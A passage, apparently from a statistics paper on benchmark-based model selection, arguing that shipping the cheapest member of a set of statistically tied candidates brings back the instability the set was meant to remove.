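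The set does help a developer when factors other than accuracy matter. If A already runs in production and belongs to the set, the scores alone give little reason to switch to B. A team can also ship B and publish the set, so that readers don't conclude from a five-item lead that B is better.

However, choosing one member brings back the instability that the set was meant to avoid. The sets {A, B} and {B, C} overlap, so they satisfy the stability guarantee. But if C is the cheapest and B the most expensive, a developer who always ships the cheapest member ships A in one case and C in the other. This switch can matter more than one made by argmax, which switches between two candidates when their scores are equal. With 500 items and a one-sided test, a rule that ships the cheapest member switches when the cheap candidate trails by about 4.8 points. Near that boundary, the results on one or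 two items determine whether the developer saves money or keeps the accuracy.
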